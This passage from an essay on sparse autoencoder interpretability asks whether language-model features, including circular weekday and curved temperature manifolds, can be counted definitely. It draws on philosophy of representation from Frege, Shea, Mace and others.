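The theory also explains why dictionaries from different seeds agree on common latents but differ on rare ones. As the Gemini dictionaries grew from 512 to 32,768 latents, the share matched between two seeds fell, but the number matched rose from 470 to 17,856. This pattern would result if larger dictionaries contained more latents that recur across seeds, along with rare latents that still vary between them.

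The theory of atomic features has more difficulty explaining the frequent latents that Paulo and Belrose could not match across seeds. Prevalence also predicted stability across seeds in Pythia-70M much less well than it predicted persistence across sizes in the embedding models. Poor training or a wrong k might explain both results, but so might an absence of atomic features in those layers.

### Does the postulate hold?

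The uniqueness theorem guarantees its conclusion only if its postulate is true. Peng and colleagues verified their theorems in Lean, so the mathematics is not in doubt, but they acknowledge that a conclusion this strong could be taken as evidence against the postulate. If the decomposition is exact, the reconstruction error must reach zero once a dictionary has all the atoms and the right k, but the curve fitted to Gemma 2 9B levels off well above zero. If weak encoders or too low a k did not cause that floor, the postulate would be false for the layer tested.

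The experiments also leave open whether the theory applies to the inner layers of language models. Most SAE research is on these layers, and Peng and colleagues describe them as a natural next step.

Even for the embedding models, the evidence mostly concerns common features. About half of the latents in the 32,768-latent Gemini dictionary did not persist. They could be rare atoms that other dictionaries had no room for, or arbitrary directions. If they are arbitrary, a network could have a definite core of common features but no definite total number of features, and most of the results above would look the same.

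The theory implies that M exists but doesn't give its value, and capacity doesn't narrow it down much. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how many neurons a layer needs for later layers to read each of m features with a weighted sum. If at most k features are present at once, a number of neurons proportional to k²·log m is enough. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons, though doubling k cuts the exponent to about a quarter. This shows that a layer can represent a very large number of features, but not how many a network actually represents.

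Peng and colleagues seem to have received no published reply as of early December 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey, still treats the existence of true underlying features as an open question. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a separate theory of atoms, with its own uniqueness proof. This theory measures angles between directions differently, so a dictionary could be well separated under one theory but not the other.

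Both versions of the hypothesis face a problem that a better k may not fix. Peng and colleagues postulate that every feature has a single direction. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that an SAE built on this assumption will split any feature that occupies two or more dimensions into multiple latents, and that the number of latents depends on how accurately the SAE has to reconstruct the feature.

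## Concepts that fill a curve or a surface instead of a direction

The days of the week are the best-known candidates for features with more than one dimension. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order, as Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). The months form a similar circle.

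Researchers call such shapes manifolds. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional counterpart. Here, each point on it represents one value of a concept, such as a day or a temperature.

### When is a feature two-dimensional?

Any two ordinary features together fill a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a rule for recognising a feature that really has two dimensions. They take the feature's coordinates on all inputs where it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits the coordinates into two parts, a and b, such that either:

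- a and b are statistically independent, or
- the inputs fall into two separate groups, and in one of them b is always zero.

A feature is irreducible if it cannot be split into independent parts or separate groups. The latitude and longitude of places are independent parts, and a set of dog breeds with one direction per breed forms separate groups. Points spread evenly around a circle form an irreducible feature. Their two coordinates are not independent, because one must be zero when the other is at its maximum, and the points cannot be split into groups that each lie along a line, because no straight line contains more than two of them.

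To find irreducible features in GPT-2, Engels and colleagues sorted SAE latents into 1,000 clusters with similar decoder directions. The clusters for weekdays, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a score that combined the two criteria. Few of the other high-ranking clusters were interpretable. The researchers could not tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

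They also tested whether models use the circle, with problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral solved 31 of 49 problems. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama 3 8B, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the other day's. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8, so finding a circle in a model does not show that the model calculates with it.

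### Do the points between the days mean anything?

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved shapes for many more concepts in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Temperatures and ages lie along curves, and colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. They moved activations in small steps between the average positions for neighbouring values to test whether these shapes affect the output. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly as the activation moved along the temperature curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) similarly reports that distances along a manifold correspond to distances between the outputs its points produce.

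How smoothly a model's behaviour changes between weekdays depends on the layer. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the weekday circle of Llama-3.1-8B at constant speed. At layer 28, close to the output, the model's behaviour changed fairly smoothly. At layer 2 it changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. Late activations translate almost directly into token probabilities, so a smooth response at layer 28 is weak evidence that the network represents anything between two days.

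Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, as if the circle also represented the time of day. The shift is real, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Sentences that expressed doubt between two days moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than along its edge.

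Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle. The evidence is good, although the scores of the weekday tokens account for part of the stepwise response. The evidence does not extend to temperature or colour, which have many more values and which they did not test.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points, each from a different manifold, with only a few manifolds present at once. An ordinary feature is the special case where the manifold is a ray from the origin.

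An SAE could represent a manifold in two ways. One is subspace capture, in which a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on the manifold, and only their strengths change from point to point. The group may need only as many latents as the manifold's subspace has dimensions. For a circle this is two, even though a single angle fixes a position on it. An SAE with non-negative strengths needs at least three for a circle centred on the origin, because two such latents reach only the part of the plane between their directions.

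In tiling, different latents cover different stretches of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering if the latents hardly overlap, so that one replaces another along the curve, and dilution if several partly redundant latents fire at each point and no compact group covers the whole manifold.

They tested this on synthetic activations in 128 dimensions, built from 48 manifolds with four present at a time. The manifolds were six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, varying the number of active latents, k, from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they measured how well a group of latents no larger than its dimension could reconstruct it. This score peaked near k = 4. The SAEs shattered the manifolds when k was lower and diluted them when it was much higher.

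The peak at 4 is hard to reconcile with the definition of capture. The eight shapes need 2.6 dimensions on average, so four of them need about ten, which is more than four active latents can reconstruct exactly. The latents formed the clearest groups at k = 8 to 16, which is closer to that total.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama activations, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. Adding latents to a manifold's group kept improving the manifold's reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions it needed, which they interpret as dilution. On the curve for years, some latents responded to the last digit, firing every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Each year therefore activates latents for two properties of its number, so these latents are not simple tiles.

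### Finding the group that a latent belongs to

If several latents share a manifold, researchers need to find the group before they can count it as one thing. Bhalla and colleagues record only whether each latent is on (s = 1) or off (s = −1), and fit an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents fire together more often than the other latents would explain, and negative if they fire together less often. Capture should produce positive couplings, shattering should produce negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture, so strong couplings of either sign suggest a shared manifold.

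In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings separated the three groups clearly and decoder similarity did not. Matching by direction is naturally weak here because tiles on opposite sides of a circle point in nearly opposite directions. The test was small, though, and Engels and colleagues had found the weekday circle by decoder similarity. The coupling method, applied to a whole dictionary, recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

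### Counting the weekdays

Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Several dictionaries, each with one direction pointing at Monday, reconstruct all seven days perfectly.

| Number | What it counts | Active per day, on average | Total strength per day, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | latents, one for each day | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | latents in two opposite pairs, at right angles | 1.86 | 1.27 |
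| 3 | latents 120 degrees apart, the fewest that can cover the plane with non-negative strengths | 1.86 | 1.64 |
| 2 | dimensions of the plane, if strengths can be negative | 1.86 | 1.27 |
| 1 | manifold, treated as a single unit | 1 | 1 |

These numbers count different things. There is one concept, it takes seven values, and two coordinates are needed to locate them. Three and four are the sizes of the groups that an SAE needs because its strengths cannot be negative. In GPT-2, the distance from the centre also varies with how strongly the feature is present. Engels and colleagues describe the resulting shape as a cone, which would raise the number of dimensions to three.

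For weekdays, both an L1 penalty and a tight limit on active latents favour a dictionary with seven tiles. This preference comes from the SAE, but Gupta and colleagues' experiments support the same number without using one. Seven tiles may therefore be a fair description of the network's states for weekdays. Engels and colleagues' interventions are compatible with this description, since they moved activations from one day to another.

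### Temperature has no natural number of tiles

A continuous concept has no such stopping point. Suppose it fills a circle of radius 1 evenly, and the SAE can use only one latent for it at a time. With n evenly spaced latents, the largest reconstruction error is sin(180°/n). Keeping the error below 0.1 takes 32 latents, keeping it below 0.05 takes 63, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 315. An open curve, such as the one for temperature, also needs more latents as the allowed error shrinks. The number of latents therefore depends on the accuracy the analyst chooses.

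Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. If a feature fills part of a sphere of radius t in d dimensions, and the SAE can use k < d latents for it at once, the number of latents needed for an error of at most ε is at least

C·(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε. Once k reaches d, a fixed set of directions is enough for any accuracy, though non-negative strengths require a few more of them. The sparsity setting therefore decides whether the number grows without limit. In their synthetic data, about 32 latents accounted for most of a 16-dimensional feature when 64 latents could be active. When only 32 could be active, this rose to about 647.

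Tiling could also leave a large dictionary with little room for rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1 + α)), and that the loss on a manifold tiled with n latents is proportional to n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, extra tiles for common manifolds take up most of the dictionary. In one simulation with a single manifold and otherwise ordinary features, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

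The same paper gives good reason to doubt that this happens in practice. When the strength of a synthetic feature varied between 0.5 and 2, trained SAEs stopped adding tiles at about two latents per dimension. The encoder probably explains this. A latent fires when a weighted sum passes a threshold, and a threshold high enough to confine it to a narrow arc at strength 2 stops it from firing at strength 0.5. Features in real networks do vary in strength, as the weekday cone shows. Michaud and colleagues also found few latents with nearly parallel neighbours in a Gemma 2 2B layer, whereas dense tiling should produce many. They leave the question open, but runaway tiling looks unlikely to explain most of the growth in SAE dictionaries.

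### Are all tilings equally good?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds explain seed dependence, because different runs can find "different but equally valid decompositions". This follows from symmetry on an evenly filled circle, where rotating all the tiles by the same angle changes neither the error nor the penalty. The symmetry argument does not apply to the weekdays, because tiles centred on the days fit better than tiles centred between them.

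Even on a filled circle, matching latents by direction, as most studies of seeds do, would miss most of the difference between runs. Suppose two runs each place seven tiles on the circle, with one run's tiles exactly halfway between the other's. Each direction then has a cosine of 0.90 with its nearest counterpart, so all seven match at the usual threshold of 0.7. But if every latent fires at constant strength on its own seventh of the circle, the firing similarity is 0.5, so none match by firing. Sliding tiles along a curve can therefore account for little of the disagreement these studies report, though a free choice of axes in a subspace with many dimensions could account for more.

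Other evidence suggests that dictionaries can agree on a shape while differing in its parts. Bhalla and colleagues compared several types of SAE and found that their decoder directions agreed weakly, but their firing patterns on inputs from one manifold agreed strongly. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. Individual latents agreed by 15% to 50%, while the subspaces they spanned agreed by more than 90% at similar penalties. The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 show a weaker version of this pattern across seeds, but they typically respond to strings of letters, which have no obvious place on a curve. Manifolds are probably one of several causes of seed dependence.

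### Every design assumes a shape

The rule that determines when a latent fires also limits the shapes it can pick out. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out these limits for common types of SAE. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. A TopK latent fires only if its activation is among the k largest, which suits concepts that differ in angle. Fixing k also builds in the assumption that all concepts have the same number of dimensions. On synthetic clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

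Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, an alternative whose latents respond to an input's distance from a learned point. It perfectly isolated a synthetic cluster that ReLU and JumpReLU latents could not separate from its neighbours. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests on Llama, however, it explained only about 62% of the variance, while most other types explained about 85%. Bhalla and colleagues also prove that when two manifolds are present together, SpaDE's learned points settle on combinations of their values. For the coloured shapes, SpaDE would learn nine points for the combinations and none for blue or square alone.

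Dalili and Mahdavi's SASA is one of two newer tools that treat a whole manifold as the unit. It replaces single latents with groups of directions that switch on and off together. In Mistral, one group contains the whole circle of months, whereas an ordinary SAE relies mainly on 12 latents to represent it. On GPT-2, SASA cut absorption across ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and countries, to 24%, compared with 46% for the best ordinary SAE. However, it preserved the model's predictions slightly less well, and automatic descriptions of its groups were less accurate.

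The bilinear autoencoders of Dooms and colleagues use squared readings. For two perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂, a latent can compute

z = (v₁ · x)² + (v₂ · x)²

On a circle in that plane, z equals the squared radius at every angle. One latent therefore responds equally to all seven days, and the position in the plane gives the day. In a layer of Qwen 3.5, when training encouraged simple latents, five or fewer dimensions accounted for most of a typical latent's structure. Otherwise the latents used far more dimensions, so the size of the latents still depended on the method.

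### Where does one manifold end?

Counting manifolds instead of latents removes some of the arbitrariness. The weekdays form one circle whether an SAE covers it with three latents or thirty, and the count no longer rises as the reconstruction becomes more accurate. But to count the manifolds in a network, researchers also have to decide where one ends and the next begins.

One of SASA's groups in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of a six-dimensional space. This could be one calendar manifold or four smaller ones. Engels and colleagues' rule favours four if the categories occupy different dimensions, because a single word is rarely both a weekday and a month. SASA kept them together, and its designers had capped every group in that model at six dimensions.

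The rule also depends on which inputs occur. Latitude and longitude count as two features only if they are independent, and for real places they are not, since some longitudes cross mostly ocean and others cross several continents. Under a strict application of the rule, location is one feature for a model trained on real geography and two for a model trained on places scattered at random. Real features rarely pass or fail exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the rule with measures of how reducible a feature is, and they acknowledge that this degree may be subjective. Researchers would then have to choose a cut-off before counting manifolds, much as they choose a similarity threshold before counting matching latents.

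## What it takes to count representational states

Counting manifolds requires a rule for where one ends, just as counting latents requires a rule for when two match. The logician Gottlob Frege explained in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) why every count needs a rule for what to treat as one unit. If someone hands us a pile of playing cards and asks for the number, we can't answer until we know whether they mean packs or cards, because the same pile is one pack and 52 cards. Frege concluded that a number belongs to a concept, such as "card in this pile", rather than to the pile itself.

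### Which concepts allow a count?

Some concepts don't allow a count. *The Measure of Knowledge* (Treanor, 2013) quotes Frege's condition for a finite number. The concept must mark off the things that fall under it in a definite way, and those things must not divide arbitrarily into parts that also fall under it. "Letter in the word 'three'" meets the condition, because there are five letters and no part of a letter is another letter. "Red" fails, because we can cut a red thing into red parts however we like. Peter Geach gave the example of "sea". People speak of the seven seas, but the word doesn't determine where one sea stops and the next begins.

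By this test, "latent in this dictionary that fires at least once on this text" is a good concept for counting, but "feature of this layer" is not. "Feature" is more like "red" than like "letter", because if a punctuation feature divides into a comma feature and a question-mark feature, each part is again a feature.

The canonical units that Leask and colleagues defined would meet Frege's condition. Atomicity prevents a unit from dividing into smaller units, and uniqueness requires a definite way of marking units off. But defining such units doesn't show that any exist. The phrase "smallest red part" is also clear enough, but a red surface might have no smallest red parts.

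Hilary Putnam's best-known example about counting is a world with three individuals. Someone who counts only individuals finds three objects, while someone who also counts every sum of individuals finds seven, namely the three individuals, the three pairs and the whole. Neither has overlooked anything. Likewise, the coloured shapes have six features if we count single colours and shapes, nine if we count the combinations that occur, 15 if we count both, and 63 if we count every group of one or more of the six values.

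In Putnam's world, though, the sums do nothing beyond what their members do, so choosing between three objects and seven is only a choice of vocabulary. A network's later layers, however, might have a separate rule for blue squares, and experiments can test for one. We have to choose a concept before counting, but some concepts fit the network's workings better than others.

### Contents are harder to count than vehicles

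Most people believe that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, although few have ever thought about it. Daniel Dennett, who gave this example, and William Lycan are among the philosophers who have discussed such tacit beliefs. If tacit beliefs count, a person may have infinitely many beliefs. Someone who believes that a room has four walls presumably also believes that it has fewer than five, fewer than six, and so on.

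No brain could store all of these beliefs separately. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes a common solution: the mind stores a core of beliefs explicitly and is merely disposed to produce the rest. The core then has a finite number of vehicles even if the contents are endless. Egan objects that supporters of this solution had not explained how a belief outside the core comes to influence thinking.

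The contents of an activation multiply in the same way. A flexible enough classifier could decode from the activation for a blue square that the input is blue, that it isn't red, or that it is either blue or a triangle. Some philosophers identify a proposition with the set of possible situations in which it is true. On that view, nine possible inputs give 2⁹ = 512 propositions, 256 of which are true of the blue square. These numbers are the same whether the network has six vehicles or nine.

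Treanor argues that counting propositions doesn't measure how much a person knows. An adult is plainly less ignorant than a ten-year-old. But if there are infinitely many truths and each of them knows only finitely many, they are ignorant of the same number, because removing a finite number of items from an infinite set leaves a set of the same size.

It is also unclear what counts as one belief. Treanor borrows a sentence from Frege, "Because ice is less dense than water, it floats on water". This sentence involves the thoughts that ice is less dense than water, that anything less dense than water floats on it, and that ice floats on water. The whole sentence expresses a fourth thought. But a person who believed only these four thoughts would not believe exactly four separate things, because the first two already contain the third.

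Treanor then supposes that we can count truths after all. Smith learns everything in a 30-volume encyclopedia. Jones spends his life in a windowless room, memorising each reading as he pulls out a tape measure, and learns at least as many basic truths as Smith. Smith still seems to know far more, so the number of items known is a poor measure of knowledge even when those items can be counted. The number of latents is a poor measure of what an SAE has found in a network for a similar reason, since the SAE that devoted 593 latents to a single direction had not found 593 times as much as it would have with one.

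One vehicle can also carry many contents. David Lewis compared belief to a map, which shows that one suburb is east of another, that they are adjacent, and that a street runs between them. No piece of the map carries exactly one of these facts. Lewis concluded that the plural "beliefs" is misleading if the mind works like a map. Robert Stalnaker replied that this confuses the vehicle with what it represents, because many propositions can be true according to a single map. Treanor accepts the distinction but thinks the contents are no easier to separate than the parts of the map.

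Conversely, two vehicles can have the same content. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* gives the example of a person who has one representation of Venus as the morning star and another as the evening star. Both refer to the same planet, but the person may behave differently depending on which one is active. This person has one feature for Venus if "feature" means a content and two if it means a vehicle.

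### Counting vehicles by what they do

Many philosophers identify vehicles by their causal role. According to *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation*, two physical structures are realizers of the same vehicle if the system's mechanisms respond to them in the same way, much as two printed copies of a word are the same word. Under this rule, two SAE latents would count as one vehicle if their contributions had the same effect on all later layers, even if their decoder directions differed.

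However, a state can keep its causal role while losing its content. Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, describes Mrs. T, an elderly woman who had been shocked by President McKinley's assassination in her youth and later lost her memory. Near the end of her life she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she didn't know what an assassination was or whether he was dead. Nearly everyone Stich asked judged that she no longer believed it. Yet the stored state might have kept all its causal powers and would have worked as before if her other memories had returned. If so, the state was still present by causal role but not by the ordinary standard for belief.

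Counting beliefs by causal role can also split what we would ordinarily judge to be one belief. If someone tells a sighted person and a blind person that there is a cat in the next room, both seem to acquire the same belief. But the experiences that could confirm or correct it are very different for the two people, so its causal role differs greatly between them.

These cases give us reason not to identify a latent by its label. Two latents with the same description can play different roles, and a latent can keep its role while changes elsewhere in the network make its old description wrong. Stich adds that everyday psychology has no ready-made object called "the content" of a belief, so anyone who wants to count contents has to define them first.

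A causal rule may also give different counts for different processes. Robert Rupert has argued that the sheer number of active vehicles can explain behaviour. For example, he says people are more likely to report seeing a face when more face representations are active in part of the cortex. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* replies that if the mechanisms treat these states alike, the states are realizers of a single vehicle. If the mechanisms treat them differently, those differences explain the behaviour, rather than the number of states.

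But two states could be interchangeable for one process and distinct for another. Similarly, an election treats all votes for a candidate alike, although the voters differ in nearly everything else they do.

Language models probably contain cases of this kind, because their components read activations in different ways. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that they have several sorts of vehicle. Directions carry some contents, and distances between activations, which attention heads compute when they compare tokens, carry others. Even a complete dictionary of directions would leave out the contents carried by distances.

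### A network with no separate beliefs

The rules so far assume that there are separate states to compare. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) built a small neural network to show how a system could store information without separate states.

Their Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, joined by 68 connection weights. They trained it on 16 coded sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have gills", until its output was above 0.9 for the ten true ones and below 0.1 for the six false ones. Each weight helps to store information about many of the sentences. They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from Network A in many places, and no separate part of it stored the added sentence.

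Everyday psychology seems to require more separation than this. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that a hotel is closed and a train is out of service, and concludes that the butler lied about staying at the hotel and returning by the train. We assume there is a fact about whether Clouseau used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Ramsey and colleagues argue that this question makes no sense for Network A, because it has no separate state for each sentence that could be active while the others are idle. They conclude that if human memory works the same way, which they don't argue, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

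One objection is that the values of the four hidden units could serve as the belief. For "Dogs have fur" the values are 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each sentence produces its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last for years, while these patterns exist only when the network receives the sentence.

Egan makes the stronger objection that a state can have effects without being a separate part at the level below. The gene for sickle-cell anaemia is a single unit in genetics and causes the disease, although the chemical structure that realizes it may have no special significance in biochemistry. Beliefs could likewise be real causes even if each one is spread across all the weights. Egan also cites a simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which researchers can add or delete one distributed representation.

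This reply is a convincing defence of beliefs, but it doesn't establish how many there are. Geneticists have independent ways of telling genes apart, such as patterns of inheritance. It is less clear how to tell Network A's beliefs apart. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set. It could therefore have 16 beliefs, 18, or one for every sentence it would judge correctly.

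Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding a hidden, separate encoding of each proposition would seriously undermine their argument. SAEs go some way towards this, because we can ask which latents contributed to a given output. But latents describe activations, which are as short-lived as the hidden patterns in Network A. The weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues comes closer because its pieces are lasting parts of the network, but nobody has shown that they correspond to single propositions.

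### Shea's requirements

Nicholas Shea offers a more constructive answer for networks of this kind. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, sets four requirements for sorting a network's states into types of vehicle. The types should:

- capture something about the mechanism by which the network performs its task;
- ignore the details of individual weights and activations;
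- be capable of appearing in other networks trained on the same task;
- help to explain why the network is right about new examples.

In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) treats clusters of activations as candidates for representational states. His example is NETtalk, a network that learned to turn written English into speech sounds. Its hidden layer separated vowels from consonants, although nobody had trained it to draw that distinction. If a new word produces an activation in an existing cluster, the later layer handles it like the familiar examples in that cluster. This explains why the network gets the new word right, provided the word shares the relevant property with those examples.

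The last requirement helps in judging SAE latents. The "starts with S" latent discussed earlier doesn't activate on "short", yet Gemma spells the word correctly. That latent therefore can't explain how Gemma spells "short", and a type that covers all S-words gives a better explanation.

The network's behaviour could also help decide between six and nine vehicles for the coloured shapes. Suppose the network never saw a blue triangle during training but responds correctly to one. The new activation is no closer to the "blue square" cluster than that cluster is to "blue circle", so the eight clusters from training don't explain the success. Separate vehicles for blue and triangle do, because the network had already learned to respond to each. If the network failed on blue triangles but responded correctly to the other eight combinations, that would favour a separate vehicle for each combination.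 Reconstruction error can't provide this kind of evidence.

However, more than one level of detail may meet the requirements. NETtalk's clusters form a tree, with vowels and consonants at the top and finer phonetic groups below. Both levels could help explain the network's performance on new words. Shea accepts that clusters may have vague boundaries and that a network may need more than one level of typing. We could count the vehicles at each level, but the total would depend on which levels we included.

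### The vehicle indeterminacy problem

Caitlin Mace, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, doubts that neuroscience has shown vehicles to be real at all. Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, addresses philosophers who think that vehicles are real even if their contents partly depend on our purposes. The argument runs as follows:

1. To show that a pattern of neural activity is real and not an artefact, scientists have to find it again at other times, in other brains and with other tools.
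2. Finding it again means showing that two patterns are the same.
3. No two patterns are exactly the same, so scientists need to know which similarities matter.
4. In practice they decide this by coarse-graining, which means ignoring some of the variation.
5. Coarse-graining can merge different vehicles or remove details that the brain relies on, so a successful match doesn't show that the pattern is one of the brain's own vehicles.

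Step 3 is a serious practical problem. Researchers can make active neurons glow green and then look for the same group in another animal. But they could define the group by the neurons' positions, the connections between them or the regions they send signals to. If the vehicle is the firing of one neuron, it could be each spike, the sequence of spikes or the average rate. The patterns match only after neuroscientists smooth the spikes or average over electrodes or animals.

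According to Mace, a better instrument does not avoid the problem either. To trust it, we would have to know that it detects real vehicles, and we would check this by comparing its results with those of other instruments. Experiments that activate neurons and observe the effects are more promising, but Mace thinks current methods are too imprecise to show exactly what has the causal power.

SAE research faces the same problem, since researchers re-identify latents with a similarity threshold that they choose themselves.

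The best realist reply is that the system itself determines which similarities matter. Shea points out that two nearby activations in a network give the next layer similar inputs, so that layer produces similar results. This is a fact about the mechanism and does not depend on what researchers find convenient. Mace's complaint about imprecise experiments also applies much less to artificial networks, where researchers can read every number and change any of them exactly. They still have to choose which changes to test, and they can push an activation to a value the network would never produce. But if they choose their tests carefully and avoid such values, they can learn which differences the later layers respond to.

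This reply makes it reasonable to believe in vehicles but doesn't guarantee that there is a definite number of them. Suppose two activations count as the same vehicle if everything later in the network responds to them in exactly the same way. This rule is transitive, so it sorts activations into definite groups. The rule works well for a computer chip. In Shea's example, every voltage up to 1.4 volts acts as a 0 and every higher voltage as a 1, so the chip has two states even though voltage varies continuously.

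In a neural network, almost any change in an activation changes the output a little, so grouping activations only when they produce exactly the same response puts nearly every activation in its own group. Relaxing the rule to "nearly the same response" makes it non-transitive. The weekdays in the early layer that Gupta and colleagues tested are enough like the chip that seven is a natural count, but the temperatures that Bhalla and colleagues studied are not. The states on the temperature curve can still be real without an exact count, as mountains in a range are.

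### Is there always a feature in between?

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) considers a different threat to counting, and asks whether SAE features could be basic parts from which a language model builds the meanings of words. The meaning of "king", for example, might consist of features such as masculine, royal and leader.

Grindrod thinks the features of an SAE are not the basic parts of meaning. An SAE's success at rebuilding activations doesn't show that its features are parts of meaning at all. If we printed every English word on paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, we could reuse some strips to make several words, but we would learn nothing from them about what the words mean. The features also look too specific to be basic. A random sample of 25 features from Gemma 2 2B included ones for roofing materials, a keyword in computer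 code and pilots' credentials. Matryoshka SAEs are supposed to put general features first, but a sample from the most general group included a feature for error handling in a particular kind of compiler.

These examples are evidence against a small vocabulary of basic meanings. They are weaker evidence against basic vehicles, because a network trained to predict all kinds of text could have an indivisible state for something as specific as roofing.

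Grindrod prefers a holistic view, on which a word's meaning depends on how similar it is to other words. Features can be points in a web alongside words, with stronger links between points whose meanings are more similar. But the points in such a web must be separate, while a feature is a direction, and between any two directions there is a third. If every direction in between is also a feature, there are infinitely many features, and it is hard to see how they could form such a web.

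Grindrod argues that our intuitions about meaning favour separate features. We don't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, or between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, whose features lie close together in Claude 3 Sonnet. The space of meanings should therefore be at least partly discrete. Grindrod allows for exceptions such as "tall", whose threshold can shift continuously with context.

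The conclusion may be right for many features, but intuition is poor support for it. Our intuitions concern meanings we can recognise, and a network could use states for which we have no word. A better reply to the threat is that a direction isn't a feature merely because it exists. Under the superposition hypothesis, an activation halfway between the salt and air-conditioning directions represents both at once, each at reduced strength. This combination adds a third feature only if we decide to count sums, as in Putnam's example.

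Experiments on the points in between are also better evidence than intuition. The weekday experiments support discreteness, but the temperature experiments are evidence against it. The continuous shapes for ages and colours suggest that the exceptions extend well beyond words like "tall".

Even if representational states were completely discrete, there could be infinitely many of them, just as there are infinitely many whole numbers. Discreteness also doesn't determine which list of states to count. Three colours and three shapes can be listed as six discrete items or as nine discrete combinations.

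## Does any fact fix the number?

If six single items and nine combinations describe the same activations equally well, there may be no fact about how many states the network has. The argument for that conclusion runs as follows:

1. If the number of representational states is a fact about a network, something other than the analyst's choices selects one decomposition, or a group of decompositions with the same number of parts.
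2. Fit to the activations does not select one.
3. Nothing else does.
4. So the number is not a fact about the network.

The philosopher W. V. Quine made a similar argument about translation. He held that everything a linguist could observe about the speakers of an unknown language would fit several incompatible translation manuals, and that no further fact makes one manual correct. Someone who rejects the argument about networks can say that there can be a fact about how many representational states a network has even if nothing selects one decomposition, or can point to something that selects one.

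### Hills and hidden lists

Even if no fact fixes the exact number of representational states, they can still be real, as the hills in a range are. There may also be rough facts about their number, since a range with no exact number of hills can still have more than three and fewer than a hundred.

A count can also depend on a choice without being arbitrary. Suppose a surveyor counts every summit from which one must descend at least 150 metres to reach a higher one. Once the surveyor has chosen that threshold, the count depends only on the land. Premise 1 seems right about a number that is supposed to hold without any such rule, but it leaves open whether each rule gives a definite number.

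Disagreement between training runs supports the argument less than it seems to, because a correct list of features may exist that the runs missed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They gave four types of SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a version of TopK that lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, found a good match for only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%.

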